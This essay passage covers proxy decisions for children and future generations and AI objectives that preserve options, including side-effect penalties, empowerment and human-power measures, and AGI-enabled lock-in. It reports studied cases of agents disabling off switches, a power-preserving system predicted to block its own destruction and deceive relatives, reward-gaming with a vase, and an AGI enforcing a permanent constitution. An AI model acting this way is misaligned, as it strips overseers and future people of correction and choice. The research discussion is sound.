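Waiting leaves the body as it was, but a girl who waits until sixteen has spent her whole childhood looking different from other girls, and if that was miserable, nobody can give her another childhood. *Techniques of Primary Vaginoplasty in Young Adults with Differences of Sex Development* (2022) notes that there is no evidence on how much growing up with ambiguous genitalia affects development and satisfaction with life. *Deferring surgical treatment of ambiguous genitalia into adolescence in girls* (Bougnères, Bouvattier and colleagues, 2017) tested whether deferral was feasible, but its preliminary results came from only seven children. Without good measurements of the harm done by waiting, a legislature that requires it is assuming that the harm is small, and a surgeon who operates at six months is assuming that it is large.

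What counts as waiting also depends on who describes it. For example, doctors who prescribe puberty blockers and doctors who refuse to can both say they are waiting.

A default also determines who has to prove their case. Under the German law, parents who want early surgery must show that the child urgently needs it or persuade a court. When the evidence is this thin, it seems right to put the burden on whoever proposes the irreversible step, at least for operations done mainly for appearance. But this is a judgement about which mistake is worse, and good evidence that waiting harms children could overturn it.

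How much harm waiting does depends partly on what adults do in the meantime. Bennecke and colleagues want families to have better information and more contact with support groups. Ines might mind her finger much less if she met other children who have one, or if her teacher stopped the staring. If the hospital's AI adviser recommends waiting whenever it is uncertain, its builders have in effect given little weight to twelve years of being stared at.

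## Building AI systems that preserve people's options

To do more than recommend waiting, the hospital's AI adviser needs a way to compare the options that each course of action would leave open. Computer scientists have tried to express "keeping options open" as a number that an AI system can include in its objective. The early versions measured the options of the robot or other agent, not those of the people around it.

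### Robots that avoid side effects

Engineers train many AI agents with a reward, a score that the agent learns to make as large as possible. If the reward depends only on crossing a room quickly, the agent will walk through a vase that stands in the way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted to prevent such damage without listing every breakable object. They could not simply ban irreversible acts, because an agent whose task is to make an omelette has to break eggs. Instead, they subtracted a penalty:

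total reward = task reward − β × options lost

The number β sets how much lost options matter compared with the task. Walking round the vase takes only a little extra time, so a modest penalty is enough to make the detour worthwhile. Making an omelette always means breaking eggs, so the agent will make one only if the reward outweighs the penalty.

Their measure of lost options is relative reachability. *R*(*x*, *s*) is how easily the agent can get from situation *x* to situation *s*, on a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (certainly and without delay). The system compares its present situation *x* with a baseline *b*, the situation it would be in if it had done nothing. It then averages the losses over all *N* possible situations and ignores any gains:

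options lost = (1/*N*) × Σ max(*R*(*b*, *s*) − *R*(*x*, *s*), 0)

A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, was the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. In one simulation, an agent with this penalty pushed a box into a corner from which it could not be recovered, while an agent with the relative reachability penalty took a longer route that kept the box movable.

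The choice of baseline mattered just as much. When the baseline was the starting situation, the agent took sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating it couldn't be undone. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt collected its reward and then put the vase back to be smashed. Comparing each step with doing nothing at that step avoided both problems.

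But Krakovna and colleagues point out that if a car's driver does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes, so a baseline of doing nothing ignores any damage the crash would have caused. Proxies face the same problem. An adviser built this way would not be penalized for letting a deaf child's best years for a cochlear implant pass, because they would also pass if it did nothing.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised the idea as attainable utility preservation. They gave the agent some extra goals besides its task. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the best score it could still expect on extra goal *i* after taking action *a* in situation *s*. The penalty adds up how much the action changes those scores, compared with doing nothing:

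penalty = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing)|

The agent's reward is its task reward minus this penalty, which is first rescaled and multiplied by a chosen weight. The extra goals can be random, and as few as five were enough in the simulations. The penalty counts gains as well as losses, because an agent that disables its off switch keeps more options than one that lets people shut it down. A version that planned ahead behaved well in all five test environments, while a version that penalised only losses disabled its off switch. Researchers still use the method, for example in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026).

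Both methods measure what the agent can still do. Suppose Owen's AI agent replaces his front-door lock with one that only the agent can open. Owen can no longer let himself in, but the agent can still bring about every situation it could before, including one in which Owen is indoors, so neither method measures a loss.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv had already introduced another measure, empowerment, in 2005. In a later paper, *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), they describe it as "quantifying the options available and visible to the organism". They treat an agent's actions as a message sent through the world to the agent's own sensors, and ask how much information could get through. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* gives the formula, which in simplified notation is:

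empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*)

Here *A* is a sequence of actions, *S* is what the agent's sensors later register, and *I* is the number of bits of information *S* provides about *A*. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing among the sequences, so empowerment measures what the agent could do, regardless of what it actually does. If eight action sequences lead to eight results that the agent can tell apart, its empowerment is 3 bits, but if all eight lead to the same result, it is zero.

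Klyubin and his co-authors proposed empowerment as a drive that might guide animals and robots, so it too measured the agent's own options. Later researchers had AI systems try to increase a human's empowerment instead. This measures the right person's options, but it ignores how much each option matters. A lamp with 1,024 colours would give Owen 10 bits of empowerment, while a key that lets him choose whether to go out would give him one bit. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that an assistant maximising empowerment can prefer to give people broad influence over things irrelevant to any goal, even when the alternative would let them attain every goal they might have. Krakovna and colleagues add that empowerment can stay the same when one option replaces another, so a penalty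 for reducing empowerment would not detect the lost option.

### Measuring what a person could attain

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed a goal-based measure of human power in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and revised it in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). They want an AI system to protect and increase this power, meaning people's ability to attain a wide range of goals. The system does not try to find out what anyone wants, since people's goals change and are hard to infer. A preference predictor would estimate whether Owen wants to stay in his house, whereas their system would estimate how likely he would be to succeed if he wanted to stay and if he wanted to leave.

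The system starts with a list of possible goals, each of which is a set of situations in which the goal counts as met. It also has a model of how a person with each goal would behave, including the mistakes they would make. For a person in situation *s*, the capability to attain goal *g* is:

- *C*(*s*, *g*) = 1 if the goal is already met
- *C*(*s*, *g*) = 0 if everything has ended and the goal is not met
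- *C*(*s*, *g*) = γ × the average of *C* over the situations that may come next, in all other cases

The discount γ is slightly below 1, so *C* is the probability of attaining the goal, reduced a little for each step of delay. The person's individual power combines these capabilities across all the goals:

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*(*s*, *g*)^ζ

These examples ignore the discount and compare only final outcomes. Someone who can attain any one of eight goals with certainty has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. With four such goals she has 2 bits, with two she has 1, and with one she has none. Halving the number of goals always removes one bit, because log₂(*k*/2) = log₂ *k* − 1. Going from eight goals to four is therefore the same loss of power as going from two to one, even though it removes four goals rather than one. Losing one goal out of eight reduces her power by about 0.19 bits. This fits the common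 view that a child with many possible careers loses little when piano lessons crowd out one of them.

The exponent ζ gives more weight to goals that a person can attain reliably. Heitzig and Potham show that their axioms require it to be above 1, and they favour 2. With ζ = 2, two goals that the person can attain with certainty give 1² + 1² = 2, or 1 bit. Four goals, each of which the person would attain half the time, give 4 × (½)² = 1, or 0 bits, the same as a single outcome that nobody can change. With ζ = 1, both sets of goals would score the same.

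Their main argument for an exponent of 2 is symmetry. A person who fully controls which of *k* outcomes happens has log₂ *k* bits. If the outcome is random whatever she does, an exponent of 2 gives the opposite score, −log₂ *k*. This symmetry is not evidence that people value reliability as much as this exponent implies.

### Favouring the least powerful

To combine different people's power, Heitzig and Potham use a formula that gives most weight to those who have least:

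*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*)

If ξ is 1, each person adds one divided by their effective number of goals to the sum, and a smaller sum means more aggregate power. If two people have two options each, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If the system leaves one of them with only one option, she adds 1 by herself, so the sum rises above 1 and aggregate power falls, however many options the other person gains.

This protection is weaker in a larger group. If three people have two options each, the sum is ½ + ½ + ½ = 1.5. If one drops to a single option while the other two rise to eight each, the sum falls to 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25, which means aggregate power has gone up. Setting ξ at log₂(*k* + 1) is enough to rule out such trades against gains to *k* other people who each start with two options. For a million people, that is about 20. The 2025 paper set ξ at 1, while the 2026 paper leaves it open and links the idea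 to minimal individual rights.

The last step combines power over time:

*L* = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣᵗ × 2^(−η*P*ₜ))^ρ]

*P*ₜ is aggregate power *t* steps from now, γᵣ discounts later steps, and E averages over possible futures. Larger values of η make the system avoid periods when people have very little power, and larger values of ρ make it avoid uncertainty. The system tends to choose actions with a higher *L* but does not always pick the highest, because the measure may miss something important about power.

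### Predicted behaviour and tests

A system using Heitzig and Potham's formula would limit the number of options it offers, whereas one that maximises empowerment would offer as many as possible. People make more mistakes when they have many options, so the best number depends on how reliably they choose. By the formula, it could be about six for one person and two for someone more easily confused. Removing an option can therefore increase a person's measured power.

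The system would also ask for confirmation. In one example, a person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time and the discount factor is 0.99 per step. Without confirmation, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is about 0.89. Asking once raises it to 0.96, but asking a second time lowers it slightly because of the delay. Heitzig and Potham say the system will eventually obey, even if the act is irreversible, because otherwise the person would not really have had that option.

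But that calculation assumes a system that counts only present power. The 2025 paper also considers a system that takes the future into account and can give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. If she has a hundred attainable goals, the system gives her the pill only if the chance of her taking it at any step is below about one in a million. It would therefore withhold the pill from someone who had thought carefully and wanted to take it.

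The system is also predicted to make binding commitments, so that people could plan around its behaviour. It would usually let people pause it, but it would disable a button that destroyed it, because they would permanently lose its help. It might also deceive people about one another, for example by telling each of two siblings that the other refuses to visit their father, so that both visit. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for false beliefs, which could discourage this, though they are unsure whether such effects are always undesirable.

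The direct test in the 2025 paper was a small simulation in which a locked door separated a person from her goal. The robot did not know the goal, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour, but the simulation included only one person and no choice like surgery or the sale of a house.

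Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared three measures: individual power, empowerment, and how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. In randomly generated one-step environments, the scores were correlated but agreed on the best situation only about half the time. A builder who picks the wrong measure could therefore get quite different behaviour. The researchers do not claim that any of the three is a safe objective by itself.

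### Which of Ines's goals to count

Suppose being stared at would keep Ines out of the swimming club. If the surgeon removes the finger now, Ines can choose whether to join the club. If everyone waits, she misses the club but can choose at sixteen whether to keep the finger. Each course leaves her two possible outcomes, or 1 bit.

If the builder lists front crawl and backstroke as separate goals, surgery now leads to three outcomes, or about 1.6 bits, so the system recommends it. If the builder instead separates keeping the finger for life from having it removed at forty, waiting leads to three outcomes and the system recommends waiting, although nothing about Ines has changed.

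This problem of counting options also affects Feinberg's right. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that results can be distorted when some goals come in many more variations than others. They suggest making every possible situation a goal, so that nobody has to write a separate list. But then the count depends on how finely the system's model of the world divides situations, which they list among the things that could go wrong. They had already warned in their 2025 paper that single-situation goals would behave badly when someone refined the model.

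Giving some options more weight than others would help. The 2025 paper considers giving more weight to plausible goals, and Krakovna and colleagues suggested using human feedback to learn which situations matter most. With sensible weights, swimming strokes would hardly affect the decision about Ines's surgery. But whoever sets the weights has decided which of her options are important, and the method was meant to avoid that judgement.

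### When it would block a good treatment

Like Feinberg's right to an open future, an AI system that preserves options would allow surgery that leaves a child infertile but saves her life. The decision is harder when the surgery would relieve suffering rather than save a life.

Suppose an operation would end a girl's pain but permanently reduce the goals she could attain from eight to four. Without surgery, she could attain any of the eight with probability *q*. After surgery, she could certainly attain any of the remaining four. The system squares the probability of attaining each goal and adds the results, which gives 8*q*² without surgery and 4 with it, so it favours surgery only if *q* is below about 0.71. If she is brave and could attain any of the eight goals with 80 per cent probability despite the pain, the total without surgery is 5.12, and the system leaves her in pain.

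Her pain matters in this calculation only if it stops her from doing things. The builder could add "being free of pain" to the list, but it would count as one goal among many unless the builder gave it special weight. A proxy who follows the best-interests standard would count the pain directly.

Heitzig and Potham also suggest using their measure as a limit on a system with a different goal. One version would forbid any act expected to lower long-run aggregate power below its present level. This might allow the surgery if her pain already reduces her power. But if the surgery were expected to lower aggregate power below that level, the limit would forbid it however much good it did.

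### People who cannot act on a goal

In the example of a permanent coma, the person can attain only one goal, staying alive, so she has zero bits of power. The system would go to great lengths to keep her out of that state. But once she is in it, her score is the same whether her carers treat her gently or neglect her. If she died and the formula still included her, she would again have one outcome and zero bits.

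A builder could add goals that others can meet for a person who cannot yet consent, such as being warm and clean. Good care would then raise her power score even though she still had no choices. Those goals may be sensible for a system to have, but the score would then measure her welfare rather than her power.

The measure works better for people whose incapacity is temporary. A patient with delirium may be unable to pursue much today, but the long-term formula counts what she will be able to do next week. It also gives the system a reason to help her recover, because she will make fewer mistakes once she is well. A healthy baby's future abilities also count, though at a discount.

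Owen's case is somewhere in between. Suppose he might want to do four things on an ordinary day at home, and he manages each half the time. That gives him 0 bits. In the care home only three are possible, but staff make sure he can do whichever he chooses, which gives him about 1.6 bits. The system would favour the sale. His remark about leaving in a coffin would carry no special weight, because staying in the house is one possible goal among others. Heitzig and Potham propose a middle ground in which the system learns people's actual goals and weights them accordingly. Owen's remark would then count, but the system would be partly predicting his preferences and would need evidence about what he meant.

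### People who do not exist yet

Heitzig and Potham's formula adds up people's power at each future time, so it can include people not yet born, but how much they count depends on the discount factor. With a factor of 0.99 per year, a loss of power sixty years from now counts about 55 per cent as much as the same loss today, and with 0.99 per month, it counts less than 0.1 per cent as much.

The formula would also give the system a reason to prevent births if it covers whoever is alive at the time. Two people with eight options each have an aggregate power of 2 bits. If a third person with eight options is born, the aggregate falls to about 1.4 bits, though nobody has lost anything. Dividing the sum by the number of people would avoid this result, but it would violate the axiom that adding an all-powerful person should change nothing. Heitzig and Potham expect problems with population ethics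 and with who counts as human, and they leave them open.

For the Basin Trust, the measure favours leaving water in the river, since people can attain little without it. More strangely, it can also favour the unanimity rule over majority rule. Sixty years on, a single resident has almost no influence over the towns' votes. If the unanimity rule makes it certain that the shares will stay fixed, she has one sure outcome, which scores 0 bits on this question. Under majority rule, the shares might have an even chance of changing whatever she does. The sum is then (½)² + (½)² = ½, and taking the base-2 logarithm gives a lower score of −1 bit.

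So if we count only the vote, the preference for reliability makes the locked-in rule look better for every resident, even though the towns together can no longer change it. Majority rule could still look better overall if it moved water to where people could do more with it. In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham suggest measuring the power of groups to attain collective goals, which would count the towns' loss, but their main formulas measure only each individual's power.

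## People not yet born and the case for binding them

Nobody could ask the Basin Trust's later residents what they wanted, because they did not exist when the AI system wrote the Trust's rules. A woman born in the sixtieth year still has to live under those rules. The main views about proxies were developed with existing people in mind, and some apply to her better than others.

Substituted judgment does not work at all here, because someone in the sixtieth year does not exist yet and, unlike Owen, has no values for a proxy to get right or wrong. Imagining a typical resident doesn't help. The proxy would have to supply her values, as with a newborn, and the rules will help form those values. Someone who grows up in a town with plenty of water may love its gardens, while someone from a dry town may think gardens are a waste. The proxy would have to know which rules she grew up under before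 working out which rules she would choose. A forecaster could still safely predict that nearly everyone will want clean drinking water, but that prediction is about what people need and can't replace anyone's decision.

Such facts can inform the best-interests standard, though it gets less certain the further it goes beyond basic needs. If irreversible choices should wait, the founders should leave what they can to later residents, but the towns need some way to share water in the meantime. Feinberg's right requires a future adult for whom someone can hold an option in trust. There will almost certainly be adults in the basin in sixty years, but the founders' decision will affect which people they are.

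### Choices that affect who will exist

Derek Parfit gave the best-known account of the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A large public policy changes where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so it also changes who is born. Parfit imagined a community that uses up its resources instead of conserving them. Life is slightly better for two centuries and then much worse for many more. The people living in those worse centuries would never have existed if the community had conserved. As long as their lives are worth living, the policy has made none of them worse off, yet it seems plainly wrong. The same problem arises when a deaf couple seeks out a deaf sperm donor, because with another donor they would have had a different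 child.

The same reasoning weakens complaints about lock-in. The woman who resents the fixed shares of water probably owes her existence to them, since under different shares her grandparents might have farmed in different towns and never met. This reasoning does not affect complaints from people who were already alive. A girl who was five when the system fixed the shares will be about sixty-five by then, and she may be right that another rule would have served her better.

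Parfit's own reply was that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone in particular. If the same number of people will live whatever the community does, the outcome is worse if those people have worse lives than the people who would have lived instead, which counts against using up the resources. But policies usually change how many people live as well as who they are, and Parfit never found a principle for those cases that satisfied him.

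The philosopher James Woodward argued that someone can violate a person's rights without leaving him worse off. Suppose an airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race, and the plane crashes. The refusal saved his life, but the airline still wronged him. The comparison with the people of a drained valley is imperfect, because the man could have been treated fairly and survived on another flight, while they would never have existed if the river had stayed full.

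Others describe the duty as owed to whoever fills a certain role. A headteacher who lets a classroom roof rot fails next year's pupils, whoever enrols, and the founders likewise owe something to whoever lives in the basin in sixty years. This comparison is also imperfect, since the pupils would exist whether or not the roof was repaired. David Boonin, in *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People* (2014), argues that we should accept the unwelcome conclusion and stop calling such choices wrong.

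Parfit's reply seems the safest basis for a duty not to drain the river, because it does not depend on anyone having been wronged. But it gives a later resident no grounds for the complaint a grown child can make to her parents, that they took something from *her*.

### Resources, abilities and time to adapt

In *Climate Change, Intergenerational Equity, and International Law*, the lawyer Edith Brown Weiss (2008) argues that a generation that did not know when it would live would want to receive the planet in at least as good a condition as any other generation does. She restates three principles from her 1989 book on fairness to future generations. Conservation of options means conserving the diversity of natural and cultural resources. Conservation of quality means leaving the planet no worse off on balance, so improvements in one place can offset damage in another. Conservation of access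 means giving each generation fair use of what it inherits.

In *Sharing Water Resources with Future Generations*, Brown Weiss asks people to conserve options by preserving the parts of diversity that make a natural system most robust, rather than as much diversity as possible, which can destabilise an ecosystem. For water, that could mean maintaining several sources, such as groundwater, rivers and desalination, and pumping less from aquifers that do not refill. She also insists that no principle should require anyone to predict what future generations will value, which gives her approach a large advantage over substituted judgment, where such predictions are necessary.

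Brown Weiss assigns these rights to generations rather than individuals, so the rights do not depend on how many people will be born or who they will be. A representative could speak for a future generation, much as a court-appointed guardian speaks for a child. The Basin Trust does well on options, since the river still runs. It may do badly on access if the frozen shares make later residents pay far more than the founders did for the same water. The principles protect resources but give little guidance on who should have the authority to reallocate them.

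In *The freedom of future people*, the philosopher Andreas Schmidt (2023) understands freedom as what people are able to do. On this view, a farmer is free to grow rice only if she can grow it, so lifting a legal ban does not make her free to do so if her field is dry. Schmidt defends "long-term liberalism", the view that freedom should be a central goal of institutions, policy and social norms, and that those who shape them should pay particular attention to how freedom will be distributed in the long-term future.

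Freedom, like money, is useful because people can want it before they know what they will use it for. Our tastes change more than we expect, and we learn what suits us partly by trying things. Schmidt argues that these reasons for valuing freedom apply equally to later people, and that some get stronger with time. If societies keep changing quickly, later people will probably want to live very differently from us, so we have more reason to leave their options open.

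Schmidt requires promoting freedom, with extra weight on gains for those who have least, and respecting persons. Respect means ensuring that everyone, including future people, has enough freedom, and not severely reducing anyone's freedom without justification, even if that person would still have enough. Present people might therefore have to accept limits on their emissions if the alternative is a minor benefit now and a large loss of freedom later. Promoting freedom gives a much stronger reason to prevent extinction than respect does, because prevention would greatly increase total freedom, whereas people who are never born do not fall below any minimum. Schmidt also assumes that someone can count options consistently, which is also a problem for measures of human power.

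Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied a related idea in March 2021. A 2019 climate law required the country to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030. According to the court's press release, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), the emissions allowed until then would largely use up the budget that an expert council had calculated for Germany. Nearly everything people do still causes emissions, so abrupt cuts after 2030 would threaten almost every kind of freedom.

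The court left the existing 2030 target in force and found no breach of the state's duty to protect people from climate change. But it objected that the law obliged the government to plan for later years only once, in 2025. It gave the legislature until the end of 2022 to set out in more detail how the targets would change after 2030. It reasoned that one generation may not use up much of the carbon budget while making only small cuts in emissions, if that leaves the next with drastic cuts. People who learn of the limits early have time to develop alternatives, and so lose less when the limits take effect.

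The people whose freedom the law violated were alive, and some were very young. The Federal Constitutional Court's full ruling, *Headnotes to the Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), accepted that the state can have a duty to protect future generations, but held that people not yet born do not yet have fundamental rights. The case avoided the non-identity problem because it rested on living complainants, and a fifteen-year-old in 2021 would exist whatever Germany emitted in 2025. The builders of the Basin Trust's system could likewise have asked how each rule would affect the youngest children in the towns for the rest of their lives. That would cover about eighty years without having to settle any dispute about the unborn.

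### How AI could make a rule last

Eighty years is too short a horizon if an AI system can keep a rule in force for much longer. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do roughly any intellectual work a human can, would make extreme kinds of lock-in technologically feasible. The philosopher William MacAskill develops the argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. The essay treats lock-in as a sharp fall in uncertainty about how some feature of society will turn out, so a society can be locked in under a ruler who could change course but almost certainly won't.

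Rulers have always died, and their successors have wanted different things. MacAskill describes how a dominant state could keep its rules in force anyway. It trains an AGI to enforce its constitution and gives the AGI control of the police and army, which by then are largely robots. It keeps copies in several places so that no single disaster can destroy the system. As later versions learn and change, officials reload the original to check that those versions still enforce the same rules. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. Human judges reinterpret old laws as circumstances change, which gives each generation some influence over the law. Reloading the original would remove much of that influence.

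Advanced technology could preserve a ruler's values in other ways. A digital copy of a ruler's mind would not age, and copies could fill every government post. People could also choose the preferences of the AI beings they create, and perhaps those of their own children. If citizens were designed to approve of a dictator, he would not need to watch them. Even without a dictator, a generation could entrench its moral mistakes by making sure its successors shared them. Individuals might also entrench their own beliefs. For example, a religious zealot might alter his mind so that no evidence could shake his faith.

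The upheavals that used to bring down regimes might also stop. A society that had already discovered every important technology would face no disruptive inventions. A world government would have no foreign rivals. If defence became much easier than attack, which MacAskill thinks plausible between star systems, the first owners of a territory could keep it indefinitely. Leaders wouldn't need any of these conditions at the start, because they might use ten years of secure power to secure another twenty, and use those twenty to secure forty.

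MacAskill estimates that about a third of the variance in how good the future might be will disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. That is a personal judgement, and the scheme for a permanent constitution needs an AGI whose goal stays fixed while it learns, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. But lock-in does not require such advanced technology. Changing the Basin Trust's shares takes fifty-five approvals, because all eleven towns must agree in five separate votes. Even if each town were 95 per cent likely to approve each time, independently of the others, the change would pass only about 6 per cent of the time. Under the same assumptions, it would pass more than 99 per cent of the time if it needed only eight of the eleven towns in two votes.

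### Commitments that expire

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests several ways to keep options open, but warns that many of the ideas may be misguided. Governments and companies could make it harder for a small group to seize power with AI, for instance by buying military AI from several suppliers and building systems that refuse to help with a coup. Countries could postpone large claims on resources in space, because the first claims might last forever. They could also try to slow an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves AI.

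The proposal most relevant to the Basin Trust is to make major new laws and institutions explicitly temporary. Each would lapse after, say, twenty years unless people reauthorised it. Because AI may speed up events, the limit could instead be a certain amount of computation. Thomas Jefferson argued in a letter to James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after nineteen years. He calculated from mortality tables that about half the adults alive at any moment would die in that time. A modern example is Intelsat, an international project to build the first global communications satellite network. It began under interim agreements, and talks on permanent ones started after five years. Forethought credits the temporary terms with helping to persuade countries other than the United States to join.

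An expiry date can also give some people an advantage. If all the Basin Trust's rules lapsed after twenty years, the towns furthest upstream could take as much water as they liked until the others accepted their terms. It would be better to keep a minimum flow in the river permanently and let only the shares expire. The old shares would then still apply during a short, fixed period of negotiation.

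MacAskill's larger aim is "viatopia", which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes as a stage from which society can reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. It is an alternative to designing a utopia, since past utopias often look horrible to later readers, and to fixing urgent problems one at a time, which gives little guidance when many arrive together. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) expects viatopia to include a very low risk of catastrophe, many moral outlooks, and careful reflection before major decisions. *Viatopia* adds goods that would be useful whatever people went on to want, such as scientific knowledge and the ability to avoid war.

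### Who pays for keeping options open

If Ines waits until she is sixteen, she both puts up with the delay and gets to choose, but when a whole society waits, some people bear the harms and others get the benefits. In *Viatopia*, MacAskill asks whether to speed up AI to cure disease and create abundance, or to slow down and invest in wisdom and security, but he does not settle the question. About sixty million people die each year. If faster progress would have saved one in twenty of them, a year's delay would mean three million more deaths, and those people gain nothing from the wider choices of someone born in 2150. They also have an ordinary claim to be rescued, which does not depend on solving the non-identity problem.

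Delay is also for the benefit of people alive now, who would suffer too if a rushed transition went badly. Defenders of delay can also appeal to the number of future people, which estimates cited by Schmidt put at a hundred trillion or more. But simply adding up interests on that scale could justify almost any sacrifice by the living. Schmidt expects fewer conflicts between the living and the unborn in practice, because policies that protect later freedom usually protect present freedom too.

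The harm a delay does depends on what is delayed. A cancer patient might die because all AI research was slowed, but postponing claims to other stars would not hurt her. Someone who wants to keep options open should therefore try to delay only the irreversible step.

Protecting options also means making some rules hard to repeal. If a bare majority can abolish elections, the first majority that does so takes that choice away from everyone after it. Forethought therefore wants viatopia to be stable enough that its structures "cannot be easily overturned". Germany's constitution, on which the climate ruling rests, has an "eternity clause" that bars amendments to its core principles. Someone in power might think it reckless not to lock in good values, since fascists could take over later, but MacAskill notes that a fascist can reason the same way about democrats.

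Under the Basin Trust's amendment rule, one town that profits from the old shares can block any change. Its founders could still offer the usual defence of such rules, that they fix how people decide and leave the outcome open. A builder should therefore test whether people could use a procedure within their working lives, as well as whether it looks neutral on paper.

### Agreements that have to come early

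Some fair agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which the United States and China each have an even chance of using AI to gain decisive power over the other. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Suppose both countries value each tenfold increase equally. An even chance of 10,000 or 1 is then worth as much to them as a certain 100, because going from 1 to 100 is the same hundredfold increase as going from 100 to 10,000. If they agree now to split everything equally, each is sure of 5,000.

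As one side becomes more confident, the bargain gets harder. A country with probability *p* of winning prefers an even split only if

*p* × log 10,000 < log 5,000

which means *p* must be below about 0.92. Above that, it will demand more than half, and once it is certain of winning it has no selfish reason to share at all. Learning more can therefore make both sides' prospects worse from where they stand today. This cannot happen to a person who chooses alone, because for her option value is never negative. A short version of the argument, Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, adds that terms agreed in shared ignorance tend to reflect mutual benefit rather than bargaining power. Dividing power might also leave the world with more than one political system, so that people could compare them.

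The obvious danger is that people will sign away things they do not understand. Forethought compares them to children, whom the law stops from taking on debt or signing long employment contracts. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became enormously rich. The essay therefore considers several limits on early deals:

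- Only people who can show that they understand a deal may enter it.
- A judge, or a later AI model, may cancel a deal that was clearly unwise given what people could have known at the time.
- Nobody may stake more than a fixed fraction, perhaps 10 per cent, of their eventual claim on future resources.
- The resources may not go towards uses that seriously harm others, such as building weapons.

States could also make agreements that last about twenty years each, although they might then compete to be in a stronger position when talks reopened. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after thirty years, partly because its signatories did not know what the continent's resources would be worth.

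Enforcement is harder, because a country that has won decisive power may break its promise. Forethought suggests that rivals could grow at the same pace and punish small breaches, or jointly build an AI-controlled force to enforce the deal. A force that neither country could capture might work, but later generations might find it just as hard to disband.

These deals are fair mainly to the parties who sign them. Neither power knows whether it will win, but both know that they exist now. Brown Weiss's imagined generation does not know when it will live, so it would also ask what the deal leaves for people born afterwards. A cap on how much the parties may divide partly addresses that concern. The Basin Trust's founders could have fixed the shares of a tenth of the water and left the rest for later residents to allocate.

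### Is a later generation like a child?

Writers who compare generations to children disagree about which generation is the child. Brown Weiss treats people alive now as trustees and later people as beneficiaries, much as Ines's parents hold some of her choices for her. *Viatopia* compares humanity today to a teenager who is unsure what to do with her life but would be wise to get an education. Parents may overrule a four-year-old because they understand more than she does, but later generations will probably know more than we do, so the teenager comparison fits better in this respect. The founders therefore had less excuse for overruling the residents of the sixtieth year than Ines's parents have for overruling her.

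The comparison with a child also leaves out Parfit's non-identity problem. Ines exists whether or not she has the operation, so she can compare her life with the one she would have had. Most people born long after a major policy cannot make that comparison, because they would not have existed without the policy. Feinberg argues that certain choices a child will make as an adult already belong to her, but his argument extends to these future people only if one of the replies to Parfit succeeds.

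A child also has a guardian who can hand over authority. When Ines is sixteen, her parents will probably be there to explain what they did and let her decide. A population includes people of every age at once and never comes of age as a whole. By the sixtieth year, most of the founders will be dead, so nobody will be left to release the towns from the rule. Jefferson's nineteen years would set a date on which the rule lapses unless the people then alive renew it. Unlike a parent, an AI system cannot be trusted to notice when the people it decides for are ready to decide for themselves, unless its builders specify in advance what should count as a sign.

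Even a regular handover may achieve little if people got their values from the rule they are supposed to judge. Feinberg accepted that children inherit values, provided they remained free to choose differently. Most children also meet teachers, friends and books from outside the family. A generation that grows up entirely under one system may have nothing to compare it with, and if its predecessors designed its preferences, it may never want to look. Builders can reduce the first problem by not putting everyone under the same rules. If three of the eleven towns managed their own share of the river differently, residents of the others could see an alternative before they voted on whether to renew.

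## Can AI predict what a person would have chosen?

Researchers cannot ask a woman who will be born in sixty years which rules she would choose, but they can ask living adults about their own medical care and test whether relatives or computers can predict the answers. A proxy who must either act on an AI's prediction or wait needs to know how accurate such predictions are. In the earlier example of four policies, a predictor had to be right 80 per cent of the time to do as well as waiting. Most of the overall accuracy figures published so far, for both relatives and computers, are closer to 70 per cent.

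### How well relatives guess

In the usual experiment, a patient who can still make decisions reads about a hypothetical illness, such as a stroke that has left her in a coma on a breathing machine, and says whether she would want doctors to restart her heart if it stopped. Her proxy, the person who would decide for her if she could not, independently predicts her answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) combined 16 such studies, with 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies. The proxies were right 68 per cent of the time. Those chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing treatment beforehand did not improve accuracy.

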